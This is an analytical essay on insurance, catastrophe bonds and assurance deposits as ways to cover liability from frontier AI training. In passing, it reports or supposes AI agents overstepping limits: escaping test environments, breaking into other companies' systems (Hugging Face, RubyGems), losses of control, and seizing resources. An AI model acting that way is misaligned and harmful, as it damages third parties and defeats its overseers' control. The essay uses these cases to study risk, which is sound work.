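Much of this insurance is silent cover, which neither promises to pay for AI losses nor excludes them. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is under silent cover. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that Trout and colleagues, who include three Aon employees, give the same figure. Some people in the industry say warnings about silent cover are overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI policies.

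Silent cover can compensate victims, but it gives a developer almost no incentive to be more careful, because its price doesn't depend on AI safety.

The worst accidents are the least likely to be covered. Standard liability policies exclude war, and many insurers added exclusions for infectious disease after COVID-19. Since 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required its cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. A developer's insurance might therefore not cover a pandemic started with a model's help, or a hostile government's use of a stolen model against a power grid, even if none of its policies mentioned AI. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* advises companies to worry more about these older exclusions than about new AI exclusions, which few policies yet contain.

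### How far AI exclusions have spread

Most American commercial insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk. ISO published a set of optional generative AI exclusions in July 2025, according to Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, and insurers could use them from January 2026. There are three versions:

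- CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) arising from generative AI.
- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for injury and property damage from the part of a policy that deals with products and completed work.

The CG 40 47 exclusion would remove far more cover from a frontier developer than from a builder who used AI for one cost estimate, who might lose cover for a claim connected with that estimate. Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion* explains that CG 40 47 defines generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including code. This definition fits every model a frontier developer trains, and it would clearly include an agent that writes code to escape a test environment.

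Bloomberg Law reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. The figure comes from Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance, but Rosanes describes it as the number already in force among 4,078 records that the company found in state filing systems up to 31 July. The records covered several kinds of policy, including errors and omissions. Because they are state-level records, an insurer that files the same exclusion in 30 states presumably counts 30 times.

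A filing also only gives an insurer permission to use an exclusion. American International Group (AIG) adopts ISO's forms automatically, and when newspapers reported in November 2025 that it had asked to exclude AI, it said it had no plans to use the exclusions, according to Futurism's *Insurance Companies Are Terrified to Cover AI*. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal (2026) in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. The count also omits most insurers outside the state filing system, and these insurers often take on large or unusual risks. The count is therefore good evidence that insurers want the option to exclude AI, but it doesn't reliably show how much cover frontier developers have lost.

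The insurer W. R. Berkley has an exclusion aimed more directly at developers. It removes cover for claims arising from the use or development of AI, and applies to directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies. Verisk is considering further optional exclusions for AI agents.

In October the head of the brokerage business at Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and would lead to more disputes. Marsh will advise clients to go elsewhere if an insurer insists on an exclusion. Brokers make money by placing insurance, but the warning about disputes is reasonable when an exclusion's wording is as broad as "arising out of". But an exclusion would force a developer that wanted AI cover to buy it separately, at a price that could reflect the developer's safety. Cyber insurance developed this way, although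 businesses could already buy separate cyber policies when ISO addressed cyber risk in its general liability forms. Trades Coverage found no comparable AI policy for contractors among insurers in the state filing system.

Insurers can also influence executives through the threat of refusing claims. The venture capitalist David Sacks, who belongs to a White House AI task force, suggested that this could strengthen the voluntary agreement AI companies signed in September. If staff reported a safety problem under the agreement, an insurer might in some circumstances refuse to cover the directors for it. Executives would then have a reason to fix the problem, but also to discourage staff from reporting it.

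### The incidents and lawsuits so far

*The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the research institute RAND on 16 September 2026, examined AI incidents, American lawsuits, state laws, and the policy wording that insurers had filed with state regulators. It looked at whether insurers were excluding AI losses, explicitly including them (affirmative cover), changing their wording in other ways, or saying nothing about AI. It found that businesses are adopting AI quickly but that the insurance is patchy.

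Misinformation was the most common kind of incident, while the lawsuits were concentrated on intellectual property. An insurer would learn little from either record about an AI agent that attacks another company's computers. RAND also identified five ways AI could cause accumulation losses across different kinds of insurance, which neither record would measure.

AI claims are still small. The insurer Allianz Commercial is tracking cases worth millions of euros each, including accidents blamed on AI safety systems in vehicles and shareholder lawsuits over misleading statements. According to IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026), these cases could cost the whole industry around $100 million, and AI is not yet among the 20 largest causes of commercial insurance losses. Allianz thinks the records miss some AI losses because insurers file them under cyber, product liability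 or crime. Even if the true total were several times higher, it would be less than the $1 billion at which the heavy-tail example begins.

### Specialist policies

Some insurers sell affirmative cover for AI. Armilla offers a liability policy through Lloyd's, and Google Cloud has arranged cover with the insurers Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re, according to National Law Review's *2025 Insurance Year in Review*. These policies mainly protect businesses against false answers, model failures and malfunctioning tools. Insurers often run simulated tests to estimate a system's error rate, which gives the customer a partial audit.

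Bloomberg Law found policy terms that would fit frontier training badly. Some policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, but a developer cannot precisely describe a model it has not yet trained. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers cannot fully control what a model does. According to a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, described in Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026), most insurers could not independently examine Claude Mythos Preview because Anthropic released it only to selected partners. Restricting a release in this way may prevent misuse but also make the model harder to insure.

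The limits are small even for ordinary lawsuits. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is demanding at least $110 million from Google because an AI search summary included the false claim that the state had sued it. That is more than twice Munich Re's $50 million limit, which would cover 0.05% of the loss from a $100 billion catastrophe.

George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest developers are willing and able to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He sells AI insurance, so he benefits from the impression of unmet demand, but his account is consistent with Shavell's analysis, because a policy of a few billion dollars would mostly protect a large developer's own money. A policy may also reassure investors and regulators that an outsider has examined the risk, even if the limit is far below the possible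 loss.

Both companies' cover is probably far smaller than their possible liabilities. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. OpenAI had also considered self-insurance, which would mean setting aside investors' money to pay claims.

Anthropic can self-insure for much more than any policy now on sale would cover. It has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. But it has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. Unless the company keeps some money in a separate fund for claims, it may have spent the cash by the time an accident happens a few years from now, leaving victims to compete with its suppliers for what remains.

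### Why the industry's capital is not available for one risk

Anthropic filed a registration statement, which companies file with the American securities regulator before selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*. National Law Review quotes its warning that for a catastrophic AI incident, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may have enough capacity or expertise. Anthropic added that its existing insurance might not cover all its liability for misuse or for its models' own behaviour.

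Companies have good reason to be pessimistic in IPO filings, because investors can sue over undisclosed risks. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly list many. The filing's statement does not estimate the insurance industry's capacity, but the industry's approximate size supports it. American property and casualty insurers had a little over $1 trillion of capital at the end of 2024, and Aon put the capital of the world's reinsurers at roughly $700 billion. These totals partly overlap. A $1 trillion loss would use up most of this capital, though a $100 billion loss would not.

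Insurers offer one developer far less than $100 billion because their capital must also cover claims for hurricanes, car crashes and factory fires. To stay solvent, they risk only a little of it on any one customer. If every American property and casualty insurer risked 1% of its capital on a single developer, together they could offer about $10 billion. If the insurers taking part held only a twentieth of the industry's capital, the total would be $500 million, which happens to match the highest limit Trout expects insurers to offer.

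Reserving more capital would also be expensive. If insurers held $100 billion against one developer's policy and wanted the 8% return assumed in the earlier premium example, the capital alone would cost $8 billion a year. For comparison, Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion.

Accumulation, the risk of many claims at once, makes insurers even more cautious. *The coverage gap*, by aicentral, reports that Kevin Kalinich of Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but he worries about a flood of claims from one faulty model. The same disaster might also reduce the value of the shares and bonds that insurers would have to sell to pay those claims.

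Insurers are competing to cover AI data centres, which Aon calls the market's biggest ever opportunity. A data centre is expensive, but insurers know what it would cost to rebuild and have long experience of fires and storms. They don't know how large the liability for a model's actions could be, and they lack long experience of such claims.

Trout and colleagues think businesses could buy billions of dollars of affirmative cover for AI agents by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. They do not expect ordinary insurance to cover the most extreme risks from frontier AI. For those risks, they recommend arrangements such as catastrophe bonds and a mutual owned by developers.

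### What missing cover reveals about the risk

An insurer may refuse a risk because it cannot estimate the probability, even if the probability is low. Insurers' reluctance may therefore not be the warning about AI that Futurism, which calls them close to rational actors, takes it to be. Suppose a developer believes it has a 0.1% yearly chance of a loss that would use up a $1 billion policy, while an insurer thinks the chance could be as high as 5%. The developer would put the expected payout at $1 million a year, but the insurer might charge $50 million. They would probably not reach a deal, whichever of them was right. If the developer did agree to pay $50 million, the insurer would have to wonder whether the developer knew of a danger that the tests had missed.

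In 2025 the Geneva Association, a research body for the insurance industry, assessed generative AI against nine standard criteria for insurability, including whether losses are random, whether the insurer can survive the largest loss, and whether customers can conceal their risk. Generative AI failed three of the criteria and was under strain on five others, CSIS reports. Mosaic, a specialist insurer, declines to cover large language models. Its European head of cyber insurance explained that the technology is "too much of a black box."

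The lack of cover is better evidence that insurers are uncertain about the risk than that the risk is high. But it does mean that no outside insurer has staked billions of dollars on a frontier developer's claim that its training is safe. A developer that disagreed with insurers about its risk could show them its test results and incident records, but it might not want to. Plentiful, cheap cover would not prove that training was safe either, since terrorism cover was plentiful and cheap before the attacks of September 2001.

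## Catastrophe bonds sold to investors

Insurers offer a frontier developer at most a few hundred million dollars of coverage. A catastrophe bond instead draws on money from hedge funds, pension funds and other investors. Some proponents also hope that the return these investors demand would show how dangerous a developer's work is.

### How the money moves

A catastrophe bond has its own special-purpose company, a separate legal entity that exists only to run the bond. Suppose investors buy $300 million of the company's notes for three years, and the company holds the money in short-term government debt as collateral. Each year the company pays investors the interest on the collateral plus the coupon, which comes from the developer. With a 12% coupon and 4% interest, investors would receive $48 million a year, including $36 million from the developer.

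If nothing meets the trigger in three years, the investors get their $300 million back. With a 2% chance of a full payout each year, their risk of losing it all over the three years is about 6%. Unlike the issuer of an ordinary bond, the developer never gets to spend the investors' money, and the coupon is in effect an insurance premium.

Holding the full amount in reserve is expensive. An insurer with $300 million can sell several policies of that size if it expects few of its customers to have accidents in the same year, but the special-purpose company can cover only one. Trout and colleagues say this is why catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of the cover in the cyber market. The disadvantage is smaller for frontier AI, because an insurer could not safely assume that a handful of similar developers would have accidents in different years. In the earlier premium example, an insurer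 holding the full $300 million limit in capital had to charge 11% of the limit, about as much as a bond might cost.

Catastrophe bonds are attractive because they draw on a large pool of money. The catastrophe bond market could reach $70 billion in 2026, according to an estimate in Bloomberg's *Hedge Fund Fermat Calls Surge in Cat-Bond Sales Breathtaking*. The Business Times' *Hedge fund money is reshaping a 180-year-old insurance model* reports Aon's 2025 figure of $136 billion for catastrophe bonds and similar investments together. Most of that money covers natural disasters, and even the whole $70 billion would pay for only 7% of a $1 trillion loss.

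### A pool for five developers

In January 2026, AI Frontiers published a proposal for AI catastrophe bonds by Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil, the law professor who would also charge developers for near misses. Reti runs Exona Lab, a start-up that measures AI risk, according to AI Frontiers' *Daniel Reti*, so he could gain business from such a market. Developers might sponsor the bonds voluntarily to protect themselves from large claims, or regulators might require a minimum amount of cover for a licence.

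Reti and Weil calculate the coupon as the expected yearly loss, as a share of the principal, plus that loss times a "risk multiple". Past catastrophe bonds had multiples of roughly 2 to 5, with higher figures for new or poorly understood risks. For AI they assume an expected loss of 2% and a multiple of 4 to 6, which gives

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%.

Reti and Weil then suppose that five developers (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) would each pay about $10 million a year. At 14%, the combined $50 million would support about $350 million of cover, and at 10% it would support $500 million. The amount of cover therefore depends on what developers might be willing to pay, not on how much damage an accident could do. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years. At the same rates, developers would together pay between $300 million and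 $700 million a year.

In this calculation the five developers share one pool, so an accident at one of them could leave the other four without cover. Splitting the bill equally would also weaken each developer's incentive to reduce its own risk. If the five are equally dangerous, each contributes 0.4 percentage points of the 2% expected loss. If one of them halves its risk, the pool's expected loss falls to 1.8%, and by Reti and Weil's formula the total bill falls from $50 million to $45 million. With an equal split, that developer saves $1 million and the other four save $4 million between them.

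Reti and Weil hope to prevent this with their independent safety rating, the Catastrophic Risk Index. Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge that depended on its score. If the index were accurate, the careful developer would keep the whole $5 million saving. Reti and Weil would build the index from the kinds of tests that METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute already run, and an industry consortium or standards body could manage it. They give no formula for turning a score into a surcharge, and anyone writing one would have as little accident data as an insurer setting premiums for training runs.

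The $5 million is five times the $1 million reduction in the expected payout on a $500 million pool. Because the formula multiplies the expected loss, a developer that reduces its risk also saves on the loading. In the earlier insurance example, the loading stayed the same, so halving the risk cut the premium by only 7%. Bonds would therefore have an advantage over insurance if investors priced them by the formula.

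### What investors charge for cyber risk

Cyber catastrophe bonds are the closest thing to a test of catastrophe bonds for AI risk. Beazley, a London insurer, issued what it calls the first cyber catastrophe bond in January 2023, according to Araullo's *Beazley adds $300m cyber cat bond as ILS strategy deepens*. A later bond raised $300 million and covers Beazley from 2026 to 2028. Artemis' *Beazley secures the biggest cyber cat bond so far* gives the terms of its three parts.

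| | Size | Expected yearly loss | Coupon | Coupon divided by expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | $140 million | 0.82% | 7% | 8.5 |
| Class B | $100 million | 1.31% | 9% | 6.9 |
| Class C | $60 million | 2.05% | 10.5% | 5.1 |

Beazley pays about $25 million a year for this cover, which has an expected payout of under $4 million. Class C has almost the same expected loss as Reti and Weil's bond, and its coupon is near the bottom of their 10% to 14% range. But Reinsurance News reports that two specialist firms modelled the risk of Beazley's bond. They had years of cyber claims to work from, so a first AI bond would presumably cost more.

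Class C has 2.5 times the expected loss of class A, but its coupon is only 1.5 times as high. Each extra percentage point of expected loss added about 2.8 points to the coupon, whereas Reti and Weil's formula implies 5 to 7. At the cyber bonds' rate of about 2.8, the careful developer in the pool would save less than $3 million a year instead of $5 million.

Demand was strong. Beazley raised its initial target from $200 million to $300 million, and the coupons settled in the lower part of its suggested range or below it. *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond* (Evans, 2026) reports that the company sought at least $200 million more in November 2026. Investors will evidently accept a risk with a fairly short record if the return is high enough. As far as public reports show, they have not yet lost principal to a cyber catastrophe, so the bonds are better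 evidence of how investors price the risk than of how the bonds pay out.

Unlike Beazley, which can't cause a wave of cyberattacks by neglecting its own computers, an AI developer that sponsored a bond could carelessly cause the accident that its investors would pay for. The risk could also change greatly during the bond's life. If the length of the tasks that agents can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will double nine times in three years. Investors would need shorter bonds, a coupon that changed with new test results, or a separate bond for each training run.

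Investors in Beazley's catastrophe bond may already carry some AI risk. If an escaped agent attacked thousands of Beazley's customers, the claims could trigger the bond, even though the developer responsible had paid none of the coupon. The AI-related bonds that brokers are discussing would protect the AI industry's own property. Singh's *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds* reports that insurers are considering bonds of up to $1 billion for data centres, mainly against earthquakes and hurricanes. Bloomberg's *Ex-Credit Suisse Team Plans $1 Billion Fund for Data Center Risk* reports that an Aon executive expected the first within a year.

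### A model of the coupon

*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) derives the return that investors would require. In its model, an investor has one unit of money, which a safe asset would turn into r. The bond would turn it into R, unless an accident met the trigger, which has probability p, and the investor lost everything. The investor's satisfaction from ending up with an amount w is 1 − e^(−aw), where a measures how much the investor dislikes risk. Satisfaction rises with w, but each extra unit of money adds less than the one before.

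In a competitive market, investors move money between the two assets until both are equally attractive:

(1 − p)(1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar).

Solving for R gives

R = −(1/a) ln[1 − (1 − e^(−ar))/(1 − p)].

With a = 1 and a safe return of 4% (r = 1.04), R is about 1.078 when p is 2% and 1.141 when p is 5%. Investors therefore want 3.8 or 10.1 percentage points more than the safe return, respectively. An investor who cared only about the average return would want 2.1 or 5.5 percentage points more.

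Investors will buy a bond only if p, the probability of losing everything, is below e^(−ar), which is about 35% in this example. An investor's satisfaction cannot exceed 1 in this model, however rich they become, so above that probability no return is high enough to make up for the risk.

The probability p comes from investors' beliefs about the AI system's effect on the world, where negative numbers mean harm. They expect an effect of μ on average, with a spread of s, and the bond pays out if the effect is as bad as τ or worse. Using the logistic distribution, which resembles a bell curve,

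p = 1/(1 + e^((μ − τ)/s)).

If μ is 4 units above τ and s is 1, p is 1.8%. Either raising μ by one unit or reducing s to 0.8 lowers p to 0.7%. Papyshev and colleagues conclude that a developer can lower its coupon by making its system safer or by disclosing more about it, because investors who understand a system are less uncertain about what it will do. The conclusion about disclosure holds only if the disclosure leaves μ unchanged. A developer that disclosed more than 80 losses of control might well lower investors' estimate of μ.

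The model's biggest omission is the developer's choice of how much care to take. Safer systems have lower coupons, but nobody in the model compares the cost of a precaution with the saving. The model therefore cannot show whether bonds would lead a developer to take enough care, whereas Shavell's model of judgment-proof firms could show this for liability. The coupon also doesn't depend on how far the harm exceeds the trigger. The investor loses one unit whether the harm only just reaches τ or is a thousand times worse, so two developers with the same p pay the same coupon even if one could do far more damage.

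The model also assumes that the investor puts everything into one bond. Real investors hold many bonds and might accept a lower return on each, yet the model's returns are lower than those Beazley had to offer. If class C's expected loss is treated as the chance of losing everything, the investor's risk aversion, a, would have to be about 2.3 to produce the 10.5% coupon. At that level of risk aversion, no bond would sell once p reached about 9%.

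### What would release the money

Beazley's bond has an indemnity trigger, meaning it pays according to Beazley's own losses. An insurer can add up its claims, but a developer might wait years to learn what it owes. Reti and Weil discuss three possible triggers for AI.

| Trigger | Speed | Accuracy | Room for manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages awarded by a court | Probably years | Matches what the developer legally owes, but misses harm that nobody sues over | The developer may defend itself half-heartedly if investors will pay |
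| A measured event, such as an AI system gaining control of a set amount of resources | Days or weeks | May pay for a harmless event or miss a costly one | The developer keeps many of the records |
| Total AI losses across the industry | Months or longer | Reflects the scale of the damage, but not who caused it | One developer can do little, but insurers may dispute which losses count |

The Hugging Face break-in shows how much a bond's payout could depend on its trigger. Suppose OpenAI had sponsored a $300 million bond. With a court trigger, the bond would have paid nothing so far, because Hugging Face did not sue and no court has ruled on the other claims. If the trigger had been an agent breaking into another company's computers, investors could have lost all $300 million over fairly modest damage. An industry trigger set at $1 billion of losses would not have come close to being met.

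A stricter definition would avoid the unnecessary payout, for instance by requiring an attack to disable a certain number of organisations for a certain time. But any such rule creates basis risk, the chance that the payout doesn't match the loss. Moreira Tomei and colleagues cite the 2024 CrowdStrike incident, in which a faulty software update disabled computers around the world, as a case where measured triggers and actual losses diverged. The theory is unfinished even for weather risks. *Optimal Catastrophe Bond Design and its Applications to Climate Change Risk* (2026) derives the best contract for a sponsor's direct losses but doesn't establish how that contract would change if payouts depended on a measured index.

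AI creates further problems of definition, as readers of AI Frontiers pointed out. An AI system might control money held in a human's name. Systems from several developers might cause an accident together. A person might use an AI system to obtain a biological weapon and then release it. A trigger based on industry losses would avoid arguments about which developer was responsible, but someone would still have to decide which losses AI had caused.

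Contracts based on industry losses exist for related risks. In August 2026 the broker Lockton Re arranged what it believes is the first such contract to combine cyber losses with property catastrophes (Evans 2026, *Lockton Re executes ILW covering property cat and cyber risks*). For AI, a trigger based on industry losses would weaken the incentive for care in the same way as the shared pool, though Reti and Weil again expect the risk index to partly make up for this.

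They suggest combining triggers. A measured event would quickly move the money into a separate account, and a court would later decide whether victims should receive it. This would protect investors from paying for harmless events, but victims would still have to wait for the court. Investors might also want a higher coupon, because a lawsuit could tie up their money for years after the bond was due to mature.

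A developer could try to manipulate the trigger in either direction. A developer facing large claims would want the trigger met so that investors' money could pay those claims, while one that nobody had sued would rather not have an event on its record. An independent body would therefore have to decide whether an event had occurred, and it would need access to the developer's logs.

Papyshev and colleagues would let each developer write its own trigger, because no regulator could list every way an AI system might misbehave. They expect investors to demand a higher return if a trigger is too narrow or too vague. This is plausible for vague triggers, but their equations imply the opposite for narrow ones. A trigger that only an extraordinary disaster could meet has a low probability, p, of being met, so investors would accept a low coupon. The developer would also welcome this, and only the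 victims of lesser disasters would lose. If a bond is meant to protect outsiders, someone who represents them has to approve the trigger.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The best-known test of a measured trigger came in June 2017, when the World Bank launched the first pandemic bonds as part of a facility for sending money to developing countries during an outbreak (World Bank, 2017). Investors bought $225 million of notes with a 6.9% coupon and $95 million of riskier notes with an 11.5% coupon, according to Artemis. They took on another $105 million of risk through swaps, contracts with a similar effect. Lincoln Daily News' *World Bank launches 'pandemic bond' to tackle major outbreaks* reported that the deal was oversubscribed by 200%.

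The trigger for the World Bank's pandemic bonds had several conditions, including the numbers of cases, deaths and affected countries, the growth of the outbreak, and a minimum duration of twelve weeks. COVID-19 far exceeded the thresholds for cases and deaths but did not reach the twelve-week mark until 23 March 2020, Artemis reports. It met the last condition on 31 March, according to Central Banking's *World Bank pays out after triggering pandemic bonds*. AIR Worldwide, the independent firm that tracked the outbreak, confirmed this on 17 April, according to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020).

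Ten days later the facility allocated $195.84 million to 64 countries, according to the World Bank's *PEF allocates US$195 million to more than 60 low-income countries* (2020). The average was about $3 million each. The Wall Street Journal's *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million* (2020) reports that bondholders lost $132.5 million of their $320 million and that other funds in the programme supplied the rest of the payout. The total was the most the contracts allowed for a coronavirus, however bad the pandemic became.

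Critics had long called the conditions slow and complicated, according to Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank pandemic bond instrument fails in COVID-19 response* (2020). In the bonds' defence, the poorest countries had reported only 4,653 cases when the trigger was met, less than 1% of the world total. But by 24 April, before the bond money arrived, those countries had 35,195 cases, according to InspenOnline's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility allocates $195m to low income countries*.

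The bonds were not a bad purchase, since investors lost $132.5 million after receiving roughly $75 million in coupons, or about $26 million a year at the stated rates. An independent firm applied the written rules, and the investors gave up their money. But the drafters had to choose the rules and the maximum payout years before anyone knew what the disaster would look like. They at least had case counts, which governments everywhere collect. The drafters of an AI bond would have no comparable measurement, and some AI accidents could do most of their damage in hours.

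### Whether investors would find the right price

Reti and Weil argue that a market in AI bonds would let investors form their own views of the risk. Trout and colleagues doubt that it would reveal much, because developers know far more than outsiders do and someone would first have to do a costly risk assessment. Reti and Weil answer that nobody would buy the bonds unless developers published risk data and accepted outside audits. That would make the bonds useful even if their price were a poor guide to the risk, though a regulator could require the same disclosure without a bond.

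A coupon also depends on how much money investors want to put into catastrophe bonds. Bloomberg reports that investors earned about 11 percentage points more on these bonds than on US government debt in early 2023, but only about 6.5 points more in early 2026, largely because new investors had entered the market. A developer's coupon could therefore fall by that much even if the developer had done nothing to become safer.

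If investors accepted a 12% coupon, Reti and Weil's formula would imply an expected loss of 4% with a risk multiple of 2, or 1.7% with a multiple of 6. This range is much narrower than the spread in expert estimates of ransomware losses, so a market price could summarise investors' opinions quite well. The quality of those opinions would depend on the tests and audits behind them.

An AI catastrophe would probably also cause technology shares to fall, which a hurricane seldom does. Investors would lose their principal just as their other investments lost value, so they would want a higher coupon. The Papyshev model leaves this out. Suppose a = 1, p = 2%, and the accident also costs the investor half a unit on shares. Adding that loss to the model raises the required return from 1.078 to about 1.104, and the premium over the safe asset from 3.8 points to 6.4, although the accident is no more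 likely. Anyone who used the original formula to infer the accident's probability from the coupon would therefore overestimate it.

Reti and Weil reply that investors could hedge by betting against technology shares, but the hedge could easily cost more than the coupon. If an accident would cut share prices by 30%, an investor with $100 million of bonds would need to bet against $333 million of shares to recover the principal. In a normal year when the shares rose by 10%, the investor would lose $33 million on the bet and earn $12 million from a 12% coupon. Options would limit the loss, but investors would have to pay for them. The bonds would appeal most to investors who already wanted to bet against technology companies.

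The auditors are another weak point. If developers pay them, they may be lenient to keep the business, as credit rating agencies were with mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Papyshev and colleagues propose having a neutral body assign auditors in rotation, banning auditors from selling advice to the developers they audit, and sending some of their reports for random review. These rules are sensible if a regulator enforces them. But Papyshev and colleagues also concede that auditors cannot predict what an AI system will do and can only certify that its developer manages risk well, so investors would still have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from that certificate.

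Investors in a catastrophe bond can lose only their principal, so the coupon would not reflect the largest losses even if investors were perfectly informed. The premium for a low layer of loss has the same limitation. In the heavy-tail example, a bond that paid out in full once losses exceeded $1 billion would have the same coupon whether the average yearly harm, counting losses up to $1 trillion, was $19 million or $231 million.

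A developer could in theory reveal more by issuing several bonds with higher and higher triggers. For a trigger at $100 billion, the yearly probability in that example would be between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 2,500. Investors charged Beazley 8.5 times the expected loss for a risk of roughly 1 in 120. For much rarer events, the coupon would consist almost entirely of loading, which would make it very hard to tell which of the two probabilities investors had assumed.

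Reti and Weil suggest that a bond that failed to sell at a plausible price would also be informative, because the risk might be higher than developers had assumed. But investors, like insurers, may avoid a risk because they cannot estimate it, and they might also dislike the bond's trigger. Investors already hesitate over liability risk. In 2025, Brad Adderley, a lawyer who arranges such deals, worked on four or five vehicles to let investors share in insurers' liability policies, but only two came to market. In Mondaq's *Commingling Of Risks*, he blames the difficulty of closing these deals and uncertainty about extreme losses.

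The coupon on an AI catastrophe bond would not reflect the risk of human extinction. *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse*, published in Hindustan Times, recounts that the economist Tyler Cowen wants people who predict an AI catastrophe to back their forecasts with trades. But an investor who expected extinction would have no reason to demand a higher return on an AI bond than on government debt, since both would be worthless afterwards.

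## Deposits posted before a training run

Under an assurance bond, the developer deposits its own money and loses it if a defined harm occurs before the release date, so the bond needs no outside investors. No government appears to require such a deposit for AI training, and none of the bills described earlier seems to include one. Trout's list of market-based proposals for AI includes shared liability among developers and tax incentives for safety, but no deposit scheme. Economists developed the idea for environmental projects whose worst effects nobody could predict, and regulators of mines and oil wells have long used simpler versions.

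### From environmental policy

Costanza and Perrings (1990), in *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*, complained that ordinary regulation led to legal fights and discouraged firms from inventing cleaner methods. They proposed making a firm post a bond large enough to cover the damage its project might do. In the version described by Costanza and Cornwell (1992) in *The 4P Approach to Dealing with Scientific Uncertainty*, the firm pays at once for any damage it is known to cause. It also puts a deposit in an interest-earning escrow account, equal to the best current estimate of the largest damage the project could do. When the firm shows that the worst case has not happened, or would be milder than first thought, it gets part of the deposit back with interest. If damage does occur, the deposit pays for repairs and possibly for compensation.

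An assurance bond moves the burden of proof to the firm. For example, independent researchers suspected OpenAI's agents of the attack on the software registry RubyGems, but in a lawsuit RubyGems would have to prove it. With a bond, the money could stay locked up until OpenAI showed that its agents were not responsible. Putting the burden on OpenAI is sensible because it has the logs.

Perrings (1989), in *Environmental Bonds and Environmental Research in Innovative Activities*, considered projects with no precedent, for which nobody can calculate probabilities. He proposed that a firm deposit the expected loss from the familiar parts of its project, plus enough to cover the worst believable case for the unfamiliar parts. Officials would revise the sum as they learned more, so the firm could reduce its deposit by paying for research that ruled out some of the dangers. It could also postpone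 the project until the required deposit had fallen far enough.

A firm would have no reason to pay for research that might increase its deposit. Perrings would use the interest on the bond to fund public research, which could look for evidence that the deposit should be larger. At 4% interest, a $5 billion deposit would provide $200 million a year. Costanza and Cornwell would return the interest to the firm, which makes the deposit cheaper but leaves this research without funding.

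### What a $5 billion deposit costs

Suppose a developer has to deposit $5 billion, and the money would have earned 8 percentage points a year more in the business than in escrow. The deposit then costs the developer $400 million a year, however safe its training is. If the developer also has a 1% chance each year of forfeiting the whole deposit, its expected loss from forfeiture is $50 million a year. The table shows what it gains by halving that chance, first with a fixed deposit and then with one that shrinks in proportion to the assessed risk.

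| | Before the improvement | After, fixed deposit | After, deposit cut to $2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of locking up the money | $400 million | $400 million | $200 million |
| Expected forfeiture | $50 million | $25 million | $12.5 million |
| Total yearly cost | $450 million | $425 million | $212.5 million |
| Yearly saving | | $25 million | $237.5 million |

A fixed deposit discourages training far more than it rewards care. The developer in the heavy-tail example, with the same 1% chance of a serious accident, causes average harm of about $79 million a year, so the deposit's total cost of $450 million could stop training that was worth doing. Yet the deposit is too small to make a $200 million safety measure that halved the risk worthwhile for the developer. The deposit would have to be $40 billion to do that, and locking up that much would cost $3.2 billion a year.

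Even the $25 million saving may not be a new incentive. A developer with $50 billion in assets that is legally liable for a $5 billion accident already stands to lose $5 billion. If the forfeited deposit goes to the victims and counts towards the damages, the developer loses no more than before. A deposit adds an incentive if the victims could not have won in court, or if the developer would have spent the money before they won. The second possibility is realistic for Anthropic, which has committed to spend huge sums on computing.

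The risk-adjusted deposit makes the $200 million measure worthwhile. But most of the saving comes from having less money locked up, and the developer could save that same amount by persuading the assessor to lower the risk estimate. The saving also depends on the developer's finances. If locking up money cost 2% a year instead of 8%, halving the risk would save only $87.5 million, and the developer would reject the measure. A smaller deposit also leaves less for the victims if the assessor underestimated the risk.

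Costanza and Cornwell expected the cost of locking up money to be minimal on average, because the deposit earns interest. That may be true for a developer that would have kept the money in government debt anyway, but one that needed the $5 billion for chips would lose much more.

### Three limits from labour economics

Economists had long wondered why employers don't ask new workers for a deposit that the workers would forfeit if they shirked. *Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, working paper 1991, published in *Ecological Economics* in 1993) draws on this research on employment to identify three limits to bonds: liquidity constraints, legal restrictions and moral hazard.

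Worst-case deposits create a liquidity problem, since a developer that deposited everything it owned would have no money left for training. Costanza and Cornwell accept that bonds favour large firms, but argue that a business unable to bear the risk should not pass it on to the public. Small firms could share a bond or choose less dangerous work. In AI, bonds could limit frontier training to the few companies with the most cash, which are not necessarily the most careful.

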